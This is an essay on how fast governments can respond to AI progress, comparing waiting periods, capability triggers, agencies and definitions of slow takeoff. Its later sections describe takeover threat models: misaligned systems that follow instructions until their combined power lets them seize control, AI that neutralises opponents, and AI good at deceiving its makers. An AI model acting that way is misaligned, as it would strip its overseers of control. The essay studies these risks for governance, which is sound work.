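A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling even six weeks "very substantial". Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. A law that bound all of them would leave the gaps between them roughly unchanged, which is the best argument for legislation over voluntary restraint. Häggström does not accept this as an excuse for waiting only 14 days in the meantime. In his view,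 anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

Others suspect that the leading companies would benefit from the rules. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said that requirements only rich laboratories can afford would let those laboratories "close the club" behind them. He added that Amodei had said a lot about aligning AI but had never addressed how to align the officials who would control it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by the company that is winning.

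Amodei answers that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air replies that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. But *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft also had a $500 million revenue test. If the bill applied only to developers that met both tests, small companies would be exempt however low the compute threshold was.

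The draft bill raises a more serious doubt about whether Anthropic will lobby for what its chief executive proposes. In a statement reprinted by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI says it was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay instead proposes letting states set stricter rules, keeping companies liable for harm even when they comply, and letting the agency act before a danger is imminent. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for a regulator that can block dangerous models and also warns against overly broad authority, but any regulator with the power to stop a company could also use that power mistakenly.

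Competition with China is harder to answer, because an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. Amodei puts American models six to twelve months ahead. Critics cite a ranking that places one Chinese model almost level with GPT-6 Astra, though a single ranking may miss much of what makes a model useful. InfoCom reports that Amodei would protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, guarding model weights and research secrets, and acting against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

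The size of the lead limits how long the waits can be. Six 90-day waits during which research stopped would take 18 months, longer than even a twelve-month lead. If companies kept working with older models, the waits would delay them by about three and a half months, which is within the lead but gives institutions only that much extra time. A longer slowdown would require either export controls that slowed China as much as the law slowed American companies, or an agreement between the two governments.

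### Deciding in advance

A trigger moves the political argument earlier without changing the pace of AI. Legislators agree in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, a certain rule applies. When a model shows that ability, officials only have to confirm it and act, so a response that would have taken years might take a few months.

AI companies already make if-then commitments of this kind. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to the rough first version of a product that a software firm releases to learn from it. They are often vague and thinly justified, but he thinks a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, and that rough commitments are better than none until then. He advises critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments. This approach suits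 companies, which can rewrite a policy in a week, but a legislature might need years to correct a rough statute. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional opposed imposing standards at that stage, doubting that policymakers could design them well.

Legislators often set the general rule and let an agency fill in and update the thresholds, but the delegated powers have to be clear. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's proposal points out that no American statute explicitly mentions training runs or limits on AI capability. A president would therefore have to stretch either the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to pace a technology. The Supreme Court has ruled, by six votes to three, that the emergency powers act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an agency could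 use a trigger to slow AI, so the slow legislative process would still have to happen once.

Triggers also depend on capability rising smoothly, and slowly enough for officials to act. Suppose, as before, that an attack on computer networks becomes practical when models reach a time horizon of 360 hours, and that officials need three months to test a model, confirm the result and issue an order. With four-month doublings, they must set the trigger at about 214 hours or lower. If doublings take two months by then, models go from 214 to 360 hours in six weeks, and the order arrives six weeks too late even though capability rose smoothly.

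A small jump would also make the trigger come too late. If one model had a horizon of 150 hours and the next had 400, the first model to cross the trigger could already carry out the attack. That step equals less than six months of progress at the current rate, far too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. A trigger works only if the gap between the warning sign and the danger is larger than the step from one model to the next. Steps look larger to officials when companies keep their intermediate models secret, and this is a good reason for Amodei's requirement that companies assess models before training them or using them internally.

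Legislators could set the trigger much lower, say at 60 hours, but it would then apply to many harmless models and win fewer votes. The sign also has to come before the danger, and a test of hacking ability gives no warning of an AI that is poor at hacking but good at deceiving its makers. Officials must also be able to detect the sign. METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, so nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model has crossed a threshold of 60 hours, let alone 214.

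Some triggers are easier to see. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause, lists several possible limits: freezing development at today's frontier, forbidding progress beyond a dangerous capability, or capping how many advanced chips anyone may hold. Capability is the most relevant to danger but the hardest to measure. Chips are the easiest to count, although the number someone holds is the weakest indicator of danger.

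Smoothness can also make it harder to tell when a trigger has been reached. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Five months later AI was already doing much of that work, and Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum running from routine coding help to full autonomy. With a spectrum this broad, a company can always argue that it has not reached the trigger. The waiting period partly avoids this problem because it starts when a company finishes training a model, a date evaluators can check.

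### Faster agencies

Amodei's earlier essay, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Speeding them up means shortening the time they take to respond, including the time before a law exists.

A standing expert agency saves time because it doesn't have to hire staff and learn the subject after a crisis has begun. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, more than half of a four-month doubling. A permanent team inside the company would avoid repeating much of that work. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, work this way.

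The United States has barely begun to build such an agency. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends overseeing drugs. Money alone would not make such an agency fast, since the FDA was the slowest agency in GAO's study.

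Kornbluh proposes making delay unattractive. Congress would write the main duties into the statute, give an expert agency its own source of funds and firm deadlines, and add default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste. Deadlines alone are weak. The aviation agency missed at least half of those Congress set for it. But if the default is strict, companies that would normally try to delay a rule have a reason to help the agency finish it.

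Her proposal also responds to legal changes. The Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. An agency with a vague mandate could therefore lose in court or lose its leaders, so Kornbluh wants the duties to be specific. She would also let citizens sue and let state attorneys general enforce federal rules, so that enforcement would not depend on one agency. Specific duties are harder to evade or overturn, but they are less flexible, so advances in AI can more easily make them outdated.

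One compromise is to set the duty in law and have experts set the technical levels by a short deadline. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh describes it, would give the government's technical, defence and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for dangerous pathogens. At the current rate, six months is one and a half doublings, while the four years that the rules GAO studied took on average is twelve. The agencies could meet the deadline and still get the levels wrong, so they would need the power to revise them just as quickly.

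### Governments that use AI

Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work. AI can compare laws across countries, sort thousands of consultation responses, draft text and check companies' reports for signs of trouble. If these tools improved along with the technology that officials regulate, governments' response time might shrink as the doubling times did.

Governments appear to be adopting AI slowly in these areas. *AI offers powerful capabilities for global regulatory intelligence* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an analysis written by ChatGPT, which cites OECD data from 2026. Of 36 governments surveyed, 35 used AI somewhere, but only 13 used it in making policy and 12 in oversight and accountability. The analysis also cites GAO's findings that American agencies lack technical experts and struggle to compete with private employers for them. These figures come second-hand from a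 chatbot, so they need checking against the originals. A government may also count as a user because of a single pilot project.

Faster drafting would have a limited effect. In the earlier example of a response that takes six and a half years, drafting takes one year, so even instantaneous drafting would leave five and a half. As in AI research, the stages that people still do at their own speed limit the overall speed. Some of those stages are slow for good reasons, such as giving the public time to comment, and AI cannot make up for a lack of votes in the legislature.

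Oversight offers more room for gains because an agency with existing legal powers can review its evidence sooner without a new vote. Inspectors could use AI to search test results and incident reports every day and to write new tests as the old ones become too easy. They would need access to the companies' records, enough staff to check the AI's findings, and some protection against relying on models from the companies they inspect.

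## Which definition of slow takeoff matters for governance?

A definition of slow takeoff is useful to a government if it helps officials judge whether they can respond within the usable window, the time in which a new rule can still make a difference. The window opens when an institution first has evidence it can act on, and it closes at the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change how the AI transition turns out. Waiting periods, triggers and better-staffed agencies are all meant to get a rule into force before the window closes. A takeoff with a nine-month window is fast for a parliament that needs 18 months to respond, however smoothly capability rises.

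A long takeoff can still leave legislators a short window to act. If a takeoff lasts six years, but legislators see nothing that persuades them until the end of the fourth and the point of no return comes at the end of the fifth, they have only one year.

### Economic and political time

Bostrom measured takeoffs in physical time. Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, doubts that this captures what matters. He imagines a world already moving 20 times faster when powerful AI arrives, perhaps because people can run emulations of human brains on computers. A six-month transition would then contain as much activity as ten years do now. He wants to know how much happens during the transition, so he suggests measuring it in what he calls economic time or political time instead.

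Economic time measures duration by how much the economy grows. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, so a takeoff lasts 40 years in economic time if the economy quadruples during it, however many calendar years that takes.

Baumann also objects to Bostrom's start and end points. AI systems have different strengths from people, so by the time a system matches people at every intellectual task, it will far surpass them at most of them. "Human-level" AI therefore marks the end of the transition, not the beginning. He would instead measure how long AI takes to go from 10% to 90% of the world's economic activity. If companies left capable systems unused, he would count the share that AI could take over.

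A simple example combines the two ideas. Suppose that human output stays constant and AI output triples every year. AI's share of total output reaches 10% when AI produces a ninth as much as people do, and 90% when it produces nine times as much. That 81-fold rise takes four years. Total output grows ninefold in that time, or a little over three doublings, so the takeoff lasts about 63 years in economic time.

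A takeoff that lasts 63 years in economic time would not give a parliament 63 years of sittings. The more AI affects the economy, the longer the takeoff lasts in economic time, so a legislature that relied on this measure would feel least hurried when the world was changing fastest. Baumann concedes that economic time breaks down if growth is zero or negative.

Political time measures a period by how much social change it contains. Ten years of political time bring ten times as much change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and values as an average year does now. Baumann finds it plausible that a takeoff could be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time. Economic and political time may also differ from each other, since politics could lag behind a sudden acceleration in growth, and an economic collapse could cause a lot of political change.

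### Measuring political change

Baumann proposes a unit for political time but no way to measure it. Someone would have to decide what to count, and different measures give different results. In the United States, 2026 was a busy year if we count shifts in opinion and turnover of seats in Congress, but Congress had passed no AI safety laws by early December.

Baumann mentions another difficulty in a footnote. If political change follows a persistent trend, ten years bring ten times as much change as one year. If it is a random walk, in which each year's movement is as likely to undo the last as to extend it, the total grows only with the square root of time, and ten times an average year's change would take a hundred ordinary years. The same takeoff could therefore last ten or a hundred years in political time, depending on which pattern political change follows, and nobody has settled that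 question.

Even a perfect index would be flawed for this purpose, because it would combine the changes institutions make with the changes that happen to them. A coup that used AI to seize a government would fit decades of political time into a week, but the legislature would still have only a week to respond. Kokotajlo's conditions for a slower takeoff share some of this ambiguity. Along with warning accidents and public awareness, they include what he calls craziness, a world in which many important things are happening fast. Such a world may make officials less complacent, but it also gives them more to deal with at once.

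### Fixed terms and notice periods

Political time isn't the right measure because many institutional timetables can't speed up along with society. A new Congress takes its seats on 3 January no matter how much has happened since the November election. A country that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to give three months' notice, and when a law gives companies two years to prepare, those are calendar years.

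*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, treats this problem most directly. They imagine squeezing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that decade, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner, but people's thinking, learning and conversation are hard to speed up, and many institutions have rigid schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

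They may overstate how much of the delay is rigid, since the emergency laws of 2008 and 2020 got through the formal steps within two weeks. People can change their minds quickly when a great deal is happening, so part of an institution's response time may run on political time. Suppose an 18-month law consists of 15 months of persuasion and bargaining and three months of fixed procedure. If society moves at four times its usual pace, and persuasion and bargaining speed up with it, the law takes under seven months, but it can't take less than three however fast society moves.

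I would not count on the fourfold speed-up. Each emergency law dealt with one visible disaster, but a takeoff could raise a dozen contested subjects in the same session, and the same committees would have to handle them. Faster decisions may also be worse. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

### Years of technology per calendar year

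Another way to time a takeoff is by how much AI speeds up progress in physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra takes as a baseline the average pace of progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in one calendar year if AI could do all of their intellectual work.

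Sceptics would answer that progress might speed up modestly, or that AI might only keep it from slowing down. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in less than a decade. On the classic fast view that Cotra describes, AI improves itself within months until it is unfathomably superhuman, then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop becomes strong only after machines have also automated the physical work behind AI. Change is then more gradual and visible earlier, but it still makes the world unrecognisable within years.

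This measure shows how far ahead lawmakers have to plan. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a rule that takes 18 months arrives 15 technological years after the evidence behind it, as if a law written for the first iPhone in 2007 came into force in 2022. The measure also shows how large a country's lead is. At 200 years of progress per calendar year, a country that is six months ahead in using AI for weapons is a century ahead in weapons.

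However, this measure gives a late warning. On the fast view, physical technology hardly improves while AI is improving itself, even though AI's own abilities rise rapidly and smoothly throughout. An official who waited for unusual batteries or robots would see little until AI was already superhuman. Cotra thinks the measure shows how a takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies. That makes it more useful to governments for planning how to absorb new technology than for deciding when to restrain the companies.

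### Four invented takeoffs

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases where the answer is known, so the four takeoffs below use made-up numbers. In each one, AI capability doubles ten times. Legislators see persuasive evidence after the third doubling, unless something prevents them from noticing, and the point of no return comes at the eighth. World output eventually doubles within a single year, after the takeoff is over.

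**Smooth over 18 months.** Each doubling takes 1.8 months. Society changes at four times its usual pace.

In a smooth takeoff over ten years, each doubling takes a year. Companies put AI to use as it improves, and world output doubles over a four-year period during the takeoff. Society changes at twice its usual pace.

Suppose capability doubles once in ten years. One company then trains a new kind of model that adds the other nine doublings in one step, and the point of no return comes two weeks later.

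In one scenario, AI capability doubles every year for ten years, but companies keep their best models for their own research and everyone else is slow to adopt the rest. World output grows at its usual rate until the ninth year, and society changes at its usual pace.

| Takeoff | Continuity | Clock time, with Bostrom's class | World output | Political time | Usable window | Does an 18-month law arrive in time? |
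|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth over 18 months | Continuous | 18 months, moderate | Fast | 6 years | 9 months | No, 9 months late |
| Smooth over ten years | Continuous | 10 years, moderate | Slow | 20 years | 5 years | Yes, with 3½ years to spare |
| Quiet years, then a jump | Discontinuity of 90 years | Almost instant, fast | Fast | 10 quiet years, then almost none | 2 weeks | Only if legislators passed it without evidence |
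| Ten years with flat output | Continuous | 10 years, moderate | Fast | 10 years | 5 years, or none if officials wait for output | Yes, if legislators act on capability |

The continuity definition puts the 18-month takeoff in the same class as the ten-year one, although the law arrives in time only in the ten-year one. Bostrom's classes do the same, because "moderate" covers anything from months to years. The output test separates those two correctly but groups the flat-output takeoff with the jump, although legislators who watched capability would have had five years to act. Measured in political time, the 18-month takeoff lasts six years, four times as long as the law takes, yet the law is still nine months late unless parliament works at least twice as fast.

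Barnett prefers "continuous" to "slow" because he thinks the length of a takeoff matters less than whether a single project breaks the trend. Ten calm years before the jump did little to help the legislators, because the dangerous model had no weaker predecessor for them to learn from. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the related claim that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power after AGI, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins. During the calm years, legislators could also have passed a general duty to test and report, but they would have had no alarming evidence to cite.

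The 18-month takeoff is the case against Barnett's advice to handle problems as they come up. One reader of *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* agreed that a continuous takeoff was more likely, but thought that dealing with many problems in the year they arise could still be too late. The advice works for a company that can withdraw a faulty model the same afternoon, but much less well for a parliament, because its hearings on the third doubling would still be going on when the eighth arrived.

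Bostrom used clock time because governments and other institutions need time to react, and only clock time distinguishes the two smooth takeoffs in the way that matters to a legislature. The number of months is more useful than his classes, but it overstates the time available because it includes the months before the evidence appears and those after the point of no return. In both smooth takeoffs, the window for action is exactly half of the total, but it could be a smaller share in a real takeoff.

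Christiano was concerned with what the world would look like before powerful AI arrived. According to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, if takeoff is fast in his sense, the risk of an AI takeover never becomes much more visible beforehand. If it is slow, many of the problems will already have appeared in weaker systems that don't threaten anyone's survival. This determines when institutions can start to respond, but Christiano did not claim that they would have enough time. He wrote in 2018 that policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond, but that the process would take only a few years and people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

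If world output stays flat, his underlying concern holds up better than his test, because weaker systems can still cause accidents, win prizes and alarm the people who build them. Output could also realistically stay flat. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten will. A reviewer of economist Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* was persuaded that AI might not transform the economy much until it was capable of taking over.

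Kokotajlo's definition comes closest to the test, because he judges a takeoff by the period leading up to the first potential point of no return. One of his scenarios is the reverse of the flat-output takeoff. A government requisitions its country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes quickly. But it is too expensive to transform the economy, and it still has to overcome restrictions that officials placed on it. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by output even though the window closed near its start.

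The ten-year smooth takeoff is the only one of the four that counts as manageable under nearly every definition. It might leave time for AI to become like nuclear power, a possibility discussed in *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*. People know that nuclear plants need extensive safety measures, and AI might acquire the same reputation after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, large but not global. Five years is enough for a disaster, an inquiry and a law, but only if little goes wrong along the way.

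### Slow for whom?

An 18-month law is only one kind of response. Other institutions need different evidence before they can start responding, so each has a different window in the same takeoff. The next table uses the nine-month and five-year windows from the smooth takeoffs and assumes, generously, that each institution gets the evidence it needs when legislators do.

| Institution | What it needs before it can start | Typical response time | Within 9 months? | Within 5 years? |
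|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with standing powers | A test result or a report | 3 days (US export order of June 2026) to several months | Yes | Yes |
| Legislature | Evidence that convinces a majority | 18 months | No | Yes |
| Voters | Something they notice themselves | Up to 26 months to elect and seat a new Congress | Sometimes | Yes |
| Treaty negotiators | Evidence that convinces rival governments | About 4½ years (Non-Proliferation Treaty, from first draft) | No | Barely |
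| Courts | A lawsuit, usually after some harm | Days for a temporary order, often years for a final ruling | Temporary order only | Usually |

Even the 18-month takeoff is slow for a regulator that already has the necessary powers, because it can act on a single test result without persuading a majority. The takeoff's continuity matters more to this regulator than its length, because the regulator relies on seeing a weaker version of each danger first. The regulator's main limit is jurisdiction, which the European Commission may have lacked over the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator without jurisdiction has to wait for the legislature to act.

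Legislatures' response time falls between the lengths of the two smooth takeoffs, so whether they can respond in time depends almost entirely on how long the window is. Political time matters more to them than to other institutions because they spend so much of their response time reaching agreement.

A treaty would come too late in all but the longest takeoffs considered here, and barely in time for those. Provisional application would shorten only the last stage. Cotra's measure is also most useful to treaty bodies. If one country's six-month lead could turn into a century of weapons technology, its rivals will not wait four and a half years for an inspection system. An existing treaty with standing inspectors works more like a regulator, which is a reason to negotiate the framework before agreeing on limits.

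Courts mostly act after harm has occurred. In the flat-output takeoff, there might be no injured party who could sue until after the point of no return, and in the jump there would be none at all. Liability can still influence companies in a short takeoff, but only if they believe courts will be able to collect damages years later.

Voters depend on what they can see for themselves, such as prices, jobs, products and accidents, so they would have more to react to in the ten-year smooth takeoff than in the flat-output one, even though capability rises at the same rate in both. Elections also come on fixed dates. If a nine-month window opens at a random point in the two-year American cycle, there is a 7 in 24 chance (about 29%) that an election falls early enough for the winners to take their seats before the window closes. The new members would still have to pass a law.

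### An end that nobody can see in advance

The usable window is the right quantity, but officials can't measure it directly, because nobody can observe the point of no return before it comes. People may not recognise it afterwards either. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes three ways to pass it while people still appear to be in charge.

A laboratory might have a superhuman AI that is confined to its computers but that nobody knows how to make safe, with competitors about to build their own and no time to convince them of the danger. Weaker systems might earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow development. Or AI persuasion tools might ruin public debate, as in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios for flat output. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends focusing on the time when people can still act, rather than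 the time of the catastrophe.

Kokotajlo also warns that influence could be lost over several years rather than on a single day, and that this may already have begun. A reader of Barnett's essay described how this could happen in a smooth takeoff. AI systems with the wrong goals would still mostly follow instructions as long as none of them could take over alone, so every company would have a strong financial reason to deploy more of them. Each company would add only a little to the risk. At some point the systems' combined power would cross a hard-to-predict threshold, and they would gain control.

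Governments make other decisions without knowing the deadline, and they can use probabilities for this one. Suppose that, once the evidence has appeared, there is a 3% chance each month of passing the point of no return. The chance that a response arrives in time is 76% if it takes nine months, 58% if it takes 18, and 30% if it takes 39, as the EU's AI Act did from proposal to entry into force. Cutting nine months from an 18-month law would therefore raise its chance of arriving in time by 18 percentage points.

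A 3% monthly risk of passing the point of no return comes to about 31% a year, close to the one-in-three chance that Christiano gave in November 2026 for superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The point of no return could come well before superintelligence or after it. The monthly risk would also probably rise as AI improved. If it only starts at 3%, the figures make the slower laws look better than they should.

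If influence fades gradually, a late law still has some value. If influence fell evenly to zero over five years, a law that took 18 months would arrive with 70% of it left. Each month of delay would lose some influence, but a legislature that had missed one deadline would still have reason to continue.

Kokotajlo's own proposal would push back the end of the window. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy plan for delaying superintelligence. A delay would give every institution more time, even if nobody knows exactly where the point of no return lies. But governments would have to agree on the delay within the window they have now.
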